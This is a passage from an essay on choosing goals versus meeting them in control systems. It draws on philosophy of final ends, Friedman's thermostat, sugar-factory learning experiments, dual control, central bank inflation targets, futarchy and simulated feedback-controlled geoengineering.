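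Henry Richardson, an American philosopher, turned this into a method in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). A final end is something a person wants for its own sake. Richardson argued that a person can reason about a vague final end by making it more specific, adding details of what, where, when and how. Many earlier philosophers had thought that reason could do little with such ends. Anything that meets the new version should also meet the old one, and the person judges the new version by how well it fits with her other ends. The council might go from "a clean river" to "a river clear enough in summer for trout to live above the bridge, at a cost that poorer households can afford". It could then work out how much oxygen trout need, and how low phosphorus levels must be to provide it.

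The US Clean Water Act of 1972 set the general goal of water fit for fish and recreation. Each state names the uses it intends for a stretch of water and sets limits to protect them. In some circumstances, a state may drop a use if achieving it would cause substantial and widespread economic and social harm, which amounts to revising the end because of the harm the means would do.

The specific version can still leave out part of what people meant. A limit of 0.10 for phosphorus doesn't protect swimmers, though half the people at the meeting may have had swimming in mind. *Ends and Means in Planning* describes a related failure, in which planners choose a general course arbitrarily and then compare ways of carrying it out very carefully. It calls the result "functional rationality" combined with "substantive irrationality". If the council had picked phosphorus because a neighbouring town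 did, even an excellent new treatment works could be an example of this failure.

Geoffrey Vickers, a British lawyer who became a senior manager of the nationalized coal industry, argued in *The Art of Judgment* (1965) that organizations put more effort into keeping things within acceptable bounds than into reaching goals. They set these bounds, or norms, through what he called appreciation, which combines a judgement of how things are with a judgement of what matters. Each judgement depends on the other, because people notice facts that bear on something they value, and their values guide them only when applied to particular facts, so applying a norm to a new case may change the norm.

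In a 1958 lecture, Vickers suggested that the history of public health could be written as a record of successive redefinitions of the unacceptable. Londoners had put up with sewage in the Thames for decades before the hot summer of 1858, when the smell in the Houses of Parliament became so bad that within weeks members passed a law to pay for new sewers. Something similar could happen in the town. Suppose that ten years after the council adopts the 0.10 limit, the river turns green for a fortnight. Older residents, who remember when it was green until October, hardly notice, but younger ones are furious. They now expect a clear river all summer, although nobody has voted to change the limit.

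### A middle position

Hume and Weber are right that no forecast can determine what a town should want, but Dewey and Lindblom are also right that people often don't know what they want until they see what they can have and what they would have to give up for it. So the separation claim must assume a narrower separation between ends and means. People can hold broad ends, such as a clean river and low bills, with little understanding of the system. To turn these into a setpoint, they must know what they would gain and give up at each available value, in terms of things they care about. They don't need to know how the system produces those results, but they must be able to revise their choice after living with it.

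Under this version, the councillor needs the last two columns of the table. She can ignore the second column and doesn't need to know about iron salts. The manager needs almost the opposite, since he can hold the river at 0.10 without knowing what the town gets for its money. The separation claim is therefore still partly right, because choosing a goal takes knowledge that correcting the system doesn't. But much of that knowledge is about the system, and self-knowledge can't replace it.

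One weakness of this position is that the table may leave out a result that matters. The engineers' table had no column for bacteria, and only someone who knew what makes swimmers ill could notice the omission. Otherwise, the council might have approved 0.10 and encouraged swimming. A person can rely on experts' forecasts only if one of the experts knows which results matter to her, or if she knows enough to ask. In the sense of understanding used here, the councillor can judge a proposal for 0.08, because it lies between two rows she has seen, but she has no way to judge a proposal to pay the farmers.

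She might ask for more columns and rows, but she can only take in so much. When Lindblom was writing, the American federal budget ran to 2,000 pages, and he doubted that any person or committee could understand it well enough to make all the comparisons a full review would require. He thought some problems were so far beyond people's information and ability to calculate that it would be better to toss a coin. If a council had to choose hundreds of setpoints, each with its own table, it would have to choose most of them in some cruder way.

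Some knowledge of consequences also comes from doing the correcting. After twenty years at the works, the manager knows that in a dry August the river above it falls from 900 litres a second to 400. The works could meet its own limit of 0.55 exactly, and the river would still contain

$$\frac{400 \times 0.05 + 100 \times 0.55}{500} = 0.15$$

milligrams per litre, half as much again as the council intended. The engineers' table described a typical summer, so it didn't show this. Travelwest's *Incrementalism (or muddling through)*, a note for transport planners, explains Lindblom's view that officials know the past sequence of steps in a way that outsiders don't. Each may seem to be talking intelligently and still find the other unsatisfactory. A council that hands the works to a distant contractor may lose the person who would have warned it about August. It could pay someone to study the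 river's flow instead, but first it would have to suspect that the flow mattered.

The middle position also holds that people should be able to revise their ends, but it doesn't specify which revisions are improvements. Suppose the town relaxes its limit from 0.10 to 0.20. This would be sensible if treatment had become three times as expensive. But people may instead have become used to green water and stopped going to the river. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster called this kind of adaptation "sour grapes", after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. One test is whether the town would go back to 0.10 if the price fell to $60 again. People who gave up the clear river because of its cost would say yes, and people who had merely got used to the green one might say no. But the woman who discovered that she wanted a footpath more than trout might also say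 no, because she had learned something about what she wanted.

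## What good control hides from those who must choose

People learn a lot about a system by watching it go wrong, so a controller that prevents this can leave them knowing less. The manager of the sewage works knew about dry Augusts because he had seen the river's phosphorus rise in them. Suppose the town had fitted a controller that cut the phosphorus in the discharge from 0.55 to 0.3 milligrams per litre whenever the river's flow fell to 400 litres a second. The river's phosphorus would have stayed at 0.10 milligrams per litre all summer, and the records would have shown nothing unusual in August.

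### Friedman's thermostat

Suppose that each unit of heating warms a house by one degree, so that

$$\text{indoor} = \text{outdoor} + \text{heating}$$

The thermostat's setpoint is 20°C, and it works perfectly. The record for three days looks like this:

| Outdoor temperature | Heating | Indoor temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 15 | 5 | 20 |

Heating and weather both affect the room's temperature, but it stays at 20 because their effects cancel out. A visitor who had never seen a furnace might conclude that heating has no effect, since there was three times as much of it on the coldest day as on the warmest and the temperature was the same. He might also conclude that the weather has no effect.

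The economist Nick Rowe calls this problem "Milton Friedman's thermostat". In a blog post that The American Prospect quotes at length, he describes a passenger watching a skilled driver hold a steady speed on a hilly road. The passenger sees the pedal go up and down while the speed stays the same. Rowe adds that a regression of speed on pedal and hill together won't help, because the two move in perfect step. It is easy to see why in the house. Take the formula

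$$\text{indoor} = a + b \times \text{heating} + c \times \text{outdoor}$$

Heating and outdoor temperature always add up to 20 in the record, so any formula with $b = c$ and $a = 20 - 20b$ fits all three days exactly. Here are three of them, with what each predicts if somebody turns the heating down from 10 to 8 on a 10-degree day:

| $a$ | $b$ and $c$ | Effect of heating | Predicted indoor temperature |
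|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Warms the house | 18 |
| 20 | 0 | None | 20 |
| 40 | −1 | Cools the house | 22 |

A thousand more days of perfect control would fit all three equally well.

The visitor can still learn from the record that a unit of heating makes up for a degree of cold, if either has any effect at all. That would be enough for him to hold the house at 20 by hand, but it wouldn't help him decide whether 22 was worth the gas. Warming the house by two more degrees would take two more units of heating if $b$ is 1 and four if $b$ is a half, and the record is consistent with both.

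A less effective controller doesn't necessarily make the effects of its actions clearer. Suppose the thermostat responds too weakly, so that when the outdoor temperature falls from 15 to 5, the heating rises only from 5 to 13. The room cools from 20 to 18, so more heating coincides with a colder room. Rowe makes the same point about a driver who presses the pedal too lightly on a hill.

Outright failure is more informative. Rowe suggests watching a car on a very steep hill, where it slows down even with the pedal on the floor. Suppose the furnace in the house can supply at most 15 units. One night it is 0 degrees outside and the room is at 15. Another night it is −5 outside and the room is at 10. The heating was the same on both nights, so the difference must come from the weather, and $c$ is 1. The earlier record had already shown that $b$ equals $c$, so $b$ is also 1, and the visitor couldn't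 have learned either value from a winter of good control.

Information Transfer Economics (2017), another economics blog, objects that Rowe's argument isn't logically valid and begs the question. The objection has some merit. A constant speed doesn't show whether the pedal works. An official who defended a useless policy by saying that its success had hidden its effects would be assuming that the policy worked, which is what he needed to prove. The thermostat example shows only that we can't tell from the record whether a policy works, so anyone who wants to know has to get evidence some other way.

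### Imperfect controllers and central banks

Real controllers leave small errors, but these may reveal little. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated an integral controller, the same type as the valve loop described earlier, for 1,000 seconds while a disturbance varied at random. The disturbance varied about 23 times as much as the error did, so the controller was good but not perfect. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The correlation between the controller's action and the controlled variable was 0.002, although the action directly drives that variable. The correlation between the action and the disturbance was −0.999, although the disturbance affects the action only through the controlled variable. Many statistical methods for finding causes in observational data assume that a cause will be correlated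 with its effect. Kennaway argues that no such method can work on a control system, because the controller's purpose is to remove that correlation.

In *The Fed's Thermostat*, a newspaper article comparing the US central bank to a thermostat, the economist Milton Friedman (2003) gave figures that illustrate this argument, though he didn't make it there. He wrote that before the mid-1980s a chart of American inflation looked like the temperature of a room without a thermostat, and afterwards like that of the same room with a fairly good one. From 1988 to 1997 each dollar changed hands more and more often, and the Federal Reserve held the growth of the money supply to 3.2% a year. Then dollars began to change hands less often, and it let the money supply grow by 7.5% a year. Inflation stayed fairly low and stable throughout. Someone who compared only money and prices would see monetary growth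 more than double with little effect on inflation, and might decide, contrary to Friedman's view, that money doesn't matter.

He thought central banks had been able to control inflation all along, but in the bad years they "pursued the wrong goals according to a wrong theory", and it took the experience of the 1970s and 1980s to discredit the theory. Other economists would dispute parts of that history, but if it is right, central bankers learned which goal to adopt from a long period of poor control, and the stable years that followed would have taught them less. Macro Market Musings' *monetary policy analysis is hard* (2017) discusses a report which found that measures of expected inflation were little use for forecasting changes in inflation. The economists who wrote it thought monetary policy had probably stabilized expectations so well that little variation was left to forecast from,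 so they didn't conclude that expectations were unimportant.

### The sugar factory

People who steer a system by hand have a related problem, because how well they steer affects what they see. The best-known evidence comes from a computer game in which the player runs a sugar factory by choosing how many workers to hire. *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) reports three experiments with simulated systems of this kind. Practice improved people's control of the system but not their answers to written questions about it. Verbal instruction alone did the reverse, but it also improved control when people had to talk aloud as they worked. Talking aloud had no effect by itself.

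The factory follows a short equation, in which $P$ is sugar output in thousands of tons and $W$ is the number of workers in hundreds:

$$P_{\text{new}} = 2W - P_{\text{old}}$$

Workforce and output both run from 1 to 12, and on about two-thirds of turns the computer shifts the output up or down by one. The target output is 9. A player whose factory is producing 6 might reasonably hire 9 (900 workers) to make 9,000 tons. Without the random shifts, her output would then alternate between 12 and 6 for as long as she kept the workforce at 9. To reach the target, she would have to hire a number halfway between the last output and 9. From 6, that means hiring 7 or 8, which gives an output of 8 or 10. The experimenters count both as on target.

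Berry and Broadbent also found that the better controllers tended to give worse answers. Some psychologists took this as a sign of two separate kinds of learning that interfere with each other, an explicit kind that people can report and an implicit kind that they can't. Eleven years later, Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) tested a simpler explanation in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*. They pointed out that there are 144 combinations of output and workforce, and that the questions were drawn from across the whole range. A good controller soon gets the factory's output close to 9 and keeps it there, so she keeps seeing the same few combinations, while a bad one sees more of them and has more to recall when questioned.

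Thirty-eight students at the University of Bonn played two blocks of 30 turns and then answered 12 questions of the form "if output is this and you hire that many, what happens next?". The researchers counted how many different transitions, or moves from one output to the next with a given workforce, each student had seen. In a further analysis, they separated ten students who had learned either almost nothing or the system very well from a middle group of 28.

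| Correlation between | Block 1, all 38 | Block 2, all 38 | Block 2, middle 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions seen and turns on target | −0.03 | −0.40 | −0.67 |
| Transitions seen and correct answers | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Turns on target and correct answers | 0.01 | −0.10 | −0.73 |

By the second block, students who spent more turns on target had seen fewer kinds of transition, and those who had seen fewer answered fewer questions correctly. Students got 56% of the questions right when they had met the transition in play and 39% when they hadn't. In the whole group, the direct link between good control and bad answers was too weak to distinguish from chance. The correlation between turns on target and correct answers was −0.73 in the middle group, partly because Buchner and colleagues had used those two scores to select the group. They hadn't used the number of transitions, so its correlations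 with those scores (−0.67 and 0.64) are better evidence.

Among the other ten, better control went with better answers (a correlation of 0.61), so the two don't have to conflict. Someone who works out the halfway rule can both hold the target and predict what would happen anywhere else in the table. The people at risk are those who have learned only enough to stay near 9.

The students didn't control the factory very well, either. They were on target for an average of 7.6 turns out of 30 in the first block and about 9 in the second. Buchner and colleagues also simulated 5,000 players who hired 900 workers on every turn. These players averaged 10.3 turns on target, because random shifts sometimes moved the factory there. In this version at least, many of the students were barely controlling the sugar factory, though people often cite it as proof that we can control what we don't understand.

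Buchner and colleagues expected that people would learn more if the target kept changing. In a second experiment, with 81 students and three blocks of 20 turns, one group kept the same target and the other got a new one in each block. The group with changing targets saw more transitions, 39.5 on average against 31.1. But these students answered only 8.2 of 24 questions correctly, against 9.7 in the other group, and were on target less often in the last block. They had probably seen too many transitions too few times each to remember them. So people can learn from watching a setpoint change only if what they see is orderly enough.

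The skill people gain in these games may also be hard to use elsewhere. Dienes and Berry (1997), in *Implicit learning*, review experiments on controlling simulated systems and learning made-up grammars and sequences. They conclude that knowledge people can't easily put into words often transfers poorly to a new task with the same underlying structure. They also caution that failing to explain a skill doesn't prove a lack of understanding, because a person who can't describe what she knows may still be able to produce it when asked a more pointed question.

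### The aquarium

In the sugar factory, every player has a target from the start. In experiments published in 1996, the psychologists Regina Vollmeyer, Bruce Burns and Keith Holyoak tested what happens without one. People adjusted the conditions in a simulated aquarium and saw how the numbers of several sea creatures changed. Some knew from the beginning which numbers they had to reach. Others had only to find out how the aquarium worked, and learned the target later. The people who began with a specific goal reached it, but when the goal changed, they did worse than those who had started without one.

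A simplified tank shows how this could happen. Suppose that each extra unit of salt adds three crabs and each extra degree of warmth adds one. A student who needs eight more crabs raises both by one and gets four, then does the same again and stops. She has hit her target in two moves and knows that salt and warmth together add four crabs, but not how many of the four come from the salt. A second student, with no target, raises the salt alone and then the warmth alone, and learns both effects in two moves. If the experimenter now asks for five more crabs without any more warmth, only the second student can work out that one unit of salt is too little and two are slightly too much. Like the visitor with the thermostat record, the first student can't separate the effects of two causes that always changed together.

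Burns and Vollmeyer (2002), in *Goal specificity effects on hypothesis testing in problem solving*, also found that people performed more accurately when their goal was non-specific. *Observation Can Be as Effective as Action in Problem Solving* (2008) repeated that result and found that specific goals also reduced accuracy in people who learned only by watching. Without specific goals, people learned as well by watching as by doing. Someone who chooses setpoints but doesn't operate the system might therefore learn a lot by watching, as long as the operator does more than hold one value.

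Not every study favours a non-specific goal. In *When the goal gets in the way*, Pretz and Zimmerman (2009) ran three experiments that asked people to predict which way a balance scale would tip with different weights at different distances from the middle. Some people with a non-specific goal discovered the rule. Among people who didn't discover it, those with a specific goal were faster and more accurate on the hard problems than those with a non-specific one. Misleading examples also led people with the non-specific goal, but not those with the specific goal, to fix on wrong ideas. Free exploration apparently helps people who find the rule, but can leave the rest worse off than if they had worked toward a specific goal.

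Psychologists disagree about the cause. In *Goal Specificity and Learning*, a review of the earlier experiments, Nhouyvanisvong and Koedinger compare three theories. The first is that working towards a target takes up so much attention that little is left for learning. The second, proposed by Vollmeyer and her colleagues, is that people with a target search for a way to reach it, while people without one search for the rules. The third is that a specific goal can help if it suits what people need to learn. Nhouyvanisvong and Koedinger find shortcomings in all three and combine parts of each. The third theory matters most here because it suggests that operators could have a target and still learn, if part of their job were to predict what the system would do at other values.

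All this evidence comes from small systems. The sugar factory has one input and one output, and the aquarium has only a few of each. Most of the participants were students, who practised for a short time and lost nothing if the crabs died. A river manager has twenty years and a strong incentive to notice how his river behaves. But he can't spend an afternoon trying settings at random, and nobody gives him a questionnaire that would reveal what he has failed to learn.

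### Learning by disturbing

Around 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described mathematically the conflict between steering a system and learning about it. When a system's behavior is not fully known, he pointed out, each control action serves two purposes: moving the system towards the setpoint and revealing how it responds. He called this dual control. The two purposes conflict because the action that brings the smallest error now may reveal very little, and a more revealing action means a larger error.

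Uncertainty can make a controller so cautious that it stays uncertain. Suppose the output is $g\,u$, the setpoint is $r$, and the controller has only an estimate of the gain $g$, with average $m$ and variance $v$. If it applies the input $u$, the average squared error will be

$$(m\,u - r)^2 + v\,u^2$$

which is smallest when

$$u = \frac{m\,r}{m^2 + v}$$

With $m = 1$ and $r = 8$, a controller that knew the gain was 1 would apply an input of 8. If $v$ is 3, the best input for the next step alone is 2. But in a noisy system a small input barely improves the estimate of the gain, so the next input is small too. A dual controller would apply more than 2 at first, which makes the average error larger at that step but smaller later. Feldbaum showed how to find the best balance in principle, by working backwards from the last step and accounting for what the controller will have learned by each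 step. The calculation is practical only for very simple systems, so engineers usually use approximations or add deliberate probing, as in extremum seeking.

The price of probing is easier to work out. Suppose the owner of the house wants to measure $b$, the effect of a unit of heating. For reasons she can't identify, the room temperature varies from night to night with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. She moves the temperature above and below the setpoint by various amounts on different nights, allowing for the weather, and adds up the squares of those deviations to get a total, $D$. By the usual formula for fitting a straight line, the standard error of her estimate, as a fraction of $b$, is

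$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{D}}$$

If $\sigma$ is half a degree and she wants a standard error of 10%, $D$ has to be 25. That could be 25 nights at one degree off, 100 nights at half a degree off, or a couple of nights at about three and a half degrees off. To halve the error, she has to put up with a $D$ four times as large.

The gentle version is plainly better for a family, since nobody minds half a degree. But it takes over three months, and if a builder knocks down a wall in that time, the data from before the change will no longer match the house. She also learns only about temperatures close to 20 degrees, so she can't use these small changes to find out whether the pipes would freeze at 8.

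She has to change the setpoint or switch off the thermostat to do any of this. If she only lit an extra fire, the thermostat would turn the furnace down and the room would stay at 20. Kennaway notes that this can be a clue, because when someone pushes on a variable and it doesn't move, something may be holding it. Moving the setpoint works much better. In another of Kennaway's simulations, the setpoint varied at random, independently of the disturbance, and the correlation between the controller's action and the controlled variable rose from 0.002 to 0.718.

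Sometimes a probe happens without anyone planning it. A few economists, known as neo-Fisherians, think that a central bank has to raise interest rates if it wants higher inflation, whereas most think that raising rates lowers inflation. They disagree about the sign of the effect, the one fact that even the simplest controller needs. In a post excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*, Rowe says that someone who doesn't know which way a steering wheel works should borrow a car, find a wide open field, make a random turn and see what happens. He thinks Sweden did something similar. Its central bank raised interest rates because it feared financial instability, inflation fell, and the bank then had to cut rates lower than before. This is only one case, and other things may also have pushed inflation down. Unlike a turn in an open field, the rate rise had results that a whole country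 had to live with. Nobody had designed it as a test, whereas the NICE-SUGAR doctors planned their comparison of two glucose targets.

### Saving understanding for goals

The first step of the separation claim still holds, since the thermostat keeps the house at 20 without any estimate of $b$. The problem is with the fourth step, the advice to apply scarce human understanding to goals before corrections. It assumes that people can move understanding from one job to the other, but the manager of the sewage works gained his by making the corrections. If a controller takes over that work, the town may choose well for some years, because it can still ask the manager. After he retires, the council will have a long record of a river at 0.10 and little idea of what 0.15 would look like.

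How serious this is depends on where else people can get the knowledge. In the house it hardly matters, since everybody knows that furnaces warm rooms, and an engineer can calculate $b$ from the size of the windows. In many homes someone also turns the heating down at night, which amounts to a small experiment every day. The loss is greatest where most of the evidence comes from the system's own history, as with a national economy. A river falls somewhere in between. The council could look at rivers in other towns, and the controller's log would show that it had cut the discharge every August, if anyone thought to ask why. (Whether people also lose their skill at a job when AI does it is a separate question.)

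The council could also regain the knowledge by letting the river rise to 0.15 for one August and seeing whether the algae return. It would first need to know enough to be confident that a month at 0.15 wouldn't do lasting damage. It would also have to explain to the anglers why it was dirtying a clean river on purpose, and after ten good summers they might not see the need.

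## Who sets the target, who meets it and how targets are revised

In the town by the river, the council sets the phosphorus limit and the manager of the sewage works meets it. Monetary policy works similarly in many countries. Someone sets a target for inflation, and a central bank adjusts interest rates to keep inflation close to it. Two other schemes go further. In one, voters would choose a measure of national welfare and betting markets would identify the policies that raise it. In the other, which exists only in climate models, an algorithm holds the Earth's temperature at whatever value somebody chooses.

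### Independence in goals and in instruments

In the early 1990s, governments in Chile, France, New Zealand and elsewhere were giving their central banks more independence. In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, Debelle and Fischer (1994) distinguished two kinds of independence. A bank with goal independence sets its own final goals, so it could decide that steady output matters more than stable prices. A bank with instrument independence chooses how to pursue its goals, whoever set them. If a government orders its central bank to make the money supply grow by 5% a year, the bank has neither kind.

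Debelle and Fischer wanted central banks to have instrument independence without goal independence. When a shock pushes inflation up, a central bank can bring it down quickly and cause a deeper recession, or bring it down slowly and accept more inflation. They thought a bank isolated from political pressure shouldn't make that trade-off alone. By their figures, reducing inflation in the first half of the 1980s cost the United States about 1.8% of GDP in lost output for each percentage point, and West Germany about 3.6%, although the German central bank was more independent. These are too few recessions to show that independence caused the difference.

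Three countries divide the work like this:

| | New Zealand | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in law | Stable prices | Stable prices, then support for the government's economic policy | Maximum employment, stable prices, moderate long-term interest rates |
| Who chooses the number | Minister of Finance | Treasury | The central bank's own committee |
| Current number | 1–3%, with a focus on 2% | 2% | 2% |
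| How it can change | The minister issues a new remit after consulting the bank's committee | The Treasury restates or changes it at least once a year | The committee amends its own statement |

New Zealand and the United Kingdom follow Debelle and Fischer's advice fairly closely. In the United States, Congress set the goal of "stable prices" and left the Federal Reserve to decide what that meant. The Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026) reaffirms the committee's judgement that 2% inflation is most consistent with its mandate. A member of Congress who voted for stable prices might have had 0% or 3% in mind, though the statement's wording makes 2% sound like a technical reading of the law.

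Even in New Zealand, the bank makes some of the value judgements. The minister's remit requires it to keep inflation on target "over the medium term". The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Introduction to the Monetary Policy Handbook* says this period has no fixed length so that the committee can vary how fast it brings inflation back. The remit also requires the committee to avoid unnecessary instability in output and employment, and the handbook acknowledges that no simple calculation can determine which instability is necessary. So the bank still largely decides how much output to give up for a quicker return to target, which is the choice Debelle and Fischer most wanted to keep from it.

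### Where 2% came from

New Zealand was the first country to adopt an inflation target. In a television interview in 1988, its finance minister, Roger Douglas, said he wanted inflation down to between 0 and 1%. Don Brash, who ran the central bank from that year, later said that the figure had come out of thin air and was meant to influence what people expected. The first formal target, in 1990, was 0 to 2%. Canada, Sweden, the United Kingdom and others adopted targets within a few years.

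The Federal Reserve discussed a numerical inflation target in private long before it published one. The Dispatch's *Why the Fed picked 2% as an inflation target* (2026) describes a 1996 meeting at which the chairman, Alan Greenspan, defined price stability as when expected price changes don't affect the decisions of businesses and households. When Janet Yellen, then a governor, pressed him for a figure, he said zero, if inflation were properly measured.

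In practice it wasn't. Later that year, a commission under the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the US consumer price index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year, partly because the index was slow to account for quality improvements. Economists had two other reasons for aiming above zero. First, employers seldom cut wages in money terms. When prices rise by 2%, a firm in trouble can lower its real labour costs by 2% with a pay freeze, but when prices are flat it may have to lay people off. Second, interest rates can't fall far below zero, because savers can hold cash instead. A central bank therefore wants rates well above zero in normal times to leave room for cuts.

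These arguments favour a target above zero, but they don't show that 2% is better than 1.5% or 3%. Central bankers looked at what other countries were doing and at the inflation they already had, and converged on a round figure. The NICE-SUGAR doctors chose their two glucose targets in much the same way, but they then tested one against the other, and no one has run a similar test for inflation.

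Alan Greenspan kept the Federal Reserve's 2% inflation target private because he didn't want to have to explain every departure from it. Ben Bernanke published it in 2012 so that people could hold the Fed to account.

### The case for 4%

After the financial crisis of 2008, the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate almost to zero and would have liked to cut it further. In February 2010 Olivier Blanchard, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, and two colleagues asked whether inflation of 4% would really do much more harm than 2%, given the extra room it would leave for cuts. The argument rests on a short formula. In normal times the interest rate is roughly

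$$i = r + \pi$$

where $\pi$ is expected inflation and $r$ is the real interest rate that neither speeds the economy up nor slows it down. If the rate can't go below zero, $i$ is also the most that the bank can cut.

| Real rate $r$ | Room to cut with a 2% target | Room to cut with a 4% target |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 points | 6 points |
| 0.5% | 2.5 points | 4.5 points |

In each of the three recessions before 2010, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates by about five percentage points or more. With a real rate of 2%, a 4% inflation target would have left enough room for a cut of that size, but a 2% target would not. The floor at zero limits the central bank much as the valve's widest opening limited the heating controller.

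Bernanke rejected a higher target that August, arguing that higher inflation would probably also be less stable and would undermine public confidence in the central bank. Economists' estimates of the best target differ. Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Johannes Wieland (2012) found that it was typically below 2%, even after allowing for the floor on interest rates, because long spells with interest rates at zero are harmful but rare in their model. Philippe Andrade and colleagues (2019) found that when $r$ falls by one percentage point, the best target rises by almost as much. Nobody can observe $r$ directly, and estimates of it fell substantially after 2008.

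Choosing between 2% and 4% depends on how often rates will hit zero, how much damage that does and how people behave when prices double every 18 years instead of 35. These are all predictions about 4% inflation, which few rich countries have held for long in recent decades. Thirty years near 2% have added little evidence about 4%, just as a winter of heating a house to 20 degrees doesn't show what 22 would cost. The separation claim's second step holds here, since the choice requires knowledge of the economy, but the people who chose the target did so without that knowledge.

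### What the Federal Reserve has changed since 2012

The Federal Reserve revised its statement of goals in 2020 and 2025, each time after a public review. It kept its 2% inflation target both times, but the 2020 revision changed what the target meant. Inflation had been slightly below 2% for most of the 2010s, and the committee said in 2020 that it would aim for an average of 2% over time. After a long period below 2%, it would therefore try to bring inflation moderately above 2%.

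If a basket of goods costs $100 and inflation runs at 1.5% for five years, the basket then costs $107.73. If the central bank returns inflation to 2% for the next five years, the price rises to $118.94. A bank that wants inflation to average 2% over the full ten years has to let it run at 2.5% for the second five, which brings the price to $121.89. Both banks have a 2% target, but someone who borrowed at the start would prefer the ten-year average.

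Within a year, inflation had risen above 2%, and the committee no longer had the problem it had designed the change to solve. In 2025 it dropped the promise to make up for past shortfalls in inflation. When it published the new statement, the Federal Reserve (2025) noted that the 2% goal had not been a focus of the review.

Kevin Warsh became chairman of the Federal Reserve in May 2026, when inflation had been above target for more than five years. In June he announced five groups of experts to examine how the bank works, including one on inflation. A reporter asked whether the groups would reconsider the target. Warsh replied that he saw no reason to revisit the target until the bank had shown again that it could meet it (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference*, 2026).

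Six weeks later Warsh was less definite. He said the Fed was sticking with 2% but left open what it might say about strategy after January. Saphir (2026), in *Fed chief Warsh faces hard choice on inflation*, reports that this hint, together with the decision not to raise interest rates, helped push the yield on 30-year government bonds above 5.2%, the highest in 19 years. Because both came on the same afternoon, nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the hint. By late August he was calling the target firm and fixed, according to Business Standard's *Kevin Warsh says inflation isn't slowing, vows to hit Fed's 2% target*.

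Business Today's *US Fed holds interest rates steady* reports that in October he announced the committee would spend one of its eight meetings in 2027, and two in 2028, on strategy alone. This is sensible for anyone who must both choose a goal and meet it, because discussion of this month's inflation figure will otherwise take up the whole meeting.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a much stricter separation called futarchy, with the slogan that we should vote on values but bet on beliefs. Voters, through their representatives, would define a numerical measure of national welfare. Anyone could propose a policy, which would become law if betting markets clearly predicted that it would raise the measure.

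Suppose the town adopts futarchy for its river. The voters decide to measure a policy's success by $W$, the number of trout an inspector counts below the bridge in five years, up to 100. Someone proposes paying the farmers upstream to use less fertilizer. An exchange then sells two contracts. The first pays $W$ dollars in five years if the town pays the farmers, and the second pays $W$ dollars if it doesn't. Once the town decides, the exchange cancels all trades in the contract whose condition wasn't met and returns the money. If the first contract trades at $62 and the second at $55, the traders expect the policy to add seven trout, and the town adopts it.

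The advantage is that voters don't need to understand hydrology. Anyone who knows something about the river, such as the retired manager of the sewage works, can make money by correcting a wrong price, and the councillors don't have to decide which expert to believe.

But the voters have to choose $W$. A trader soon notices that the town could tip a lorryload of hatchery trout into the river on the morning of the count, and traders correctly bid the price of the matching contract up to 100. To write a measure that rules this out, the voters would have to foresee how it could rise without the river getting better, which takes knowledge of trout and of how inspectors count them. The tomato grower had the same problem with her scale, but futarchy makes it worse because it pays clever people to find whatever raises the number. If Lindblom was right that people learn what they value by comparing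 real options, the voters must also define their values while they have few options to compare.

The voters could change the measure once they had seen the lorry, but traders would still hold five-year contracts based on the old one. If the exchange pays out on those contracts by the old measure, prices keep guiding the town towards something it no longer wants. If it pays out by the new one, traders have to guess what future voters will care about, so prices no longer forecast only the effects of policy.

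Even with a perfect measure of welfare, the prices can mislead. Suppose a town will build a flood wall only if engineers find that the river is about to burst its banks. Traders know that if the wall is built, the town is probably in trouble, so welfare "if the wall is built" trades low, even though the wall would help. High blood glucose misled doctors in the same way, because it was a sign of serious illness. Deciding a small share of proposals at random would fix this, as randomization did in the glucose trials, but a town might object to having its flood defences chosen by lot.

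Since 2023, MetaDAO has used a version of futarchy to govern cryptocurrency projects. It measures success by the market price of each project's own token. Token holders mostly agree that they want the price to rise, so they largely avoid the difficult task of agreeing on a goal.

### Temperature targets in climate models

Some scientists have suggested cooling the Earth by releasing sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere, where it forms droplets that reflect sunlight, as it does after a big volcanic eruption. In 2017 Ben Kravitz and colleagues published the first simulations in which a feedback algorithm used such releases to hold several temperature targets at once. They assumed very high greenhouse gas emissions from 2020 to 2099, and tried to keep three quantities at their 2020 values. Write $T$ for the temperature at a place, $\psi$ for its latitude, and a bar for the average over the whole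 surface of the Earth. The three were

$$T_0 = \overline{T}, \qquad T_1 = \overline{T \sin\psi}, \qquad T_2 = \overline{T\,\tfrac{1}{2}(3\sin^2\psi - 1)}$$

$T_0$ is the global average. $T_1$ weights temperature by the sine of the latitude, which is positive in the north and negative in the south, so it rises when the north warms more than the south. The weights in $T_2$ are negative near the equator and positive near the poles, so it rises when the poles warm more than the tropics.

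The simulated releases took place at 15 and 30 degrees north and south. Once a year, the algorithm compared the three quantities with their targets and adjusted the four release rates based on the latest errors and, like the valve loop, on their accumulated total. The researchers had already simulated releases at single latitudes to estimate the effect of each, and feedback corrected the small errors in those estimates. The global average temperature stayed within a few tenths of a degree of its target, when it would otherwise have risen by several degrees. In the last year, the algorithm set the releases at 51 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, about three times what Mount Pinatubo released in 1991.

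The controller did less well on things that weren't targets. Because the three targets were annual averages, summers came out too cool and winters too warm. Rainfall also fell below its 2020 level, because dimming sunlight reduces rainfall more per degree than carbon dioxide increases it. Govindasamy Bala and colleagues (2008) found in another model that each degree of warming from carbon dioxide adds about 1.5% to global rainfall, while each degree of cooling from dimmer sunlight removes about 2.4%. At those rates, 2 degrees of carbon dioxide warming would add 3% and cancelling it would remove 4.8%, leaving rainfall 1.8% lower than it began. To keep rainfall where it was, the controller would have to cool by only 1.25 degrees and leave 0.75 degrees of warming, so it could not restore both temperature and rainfall.

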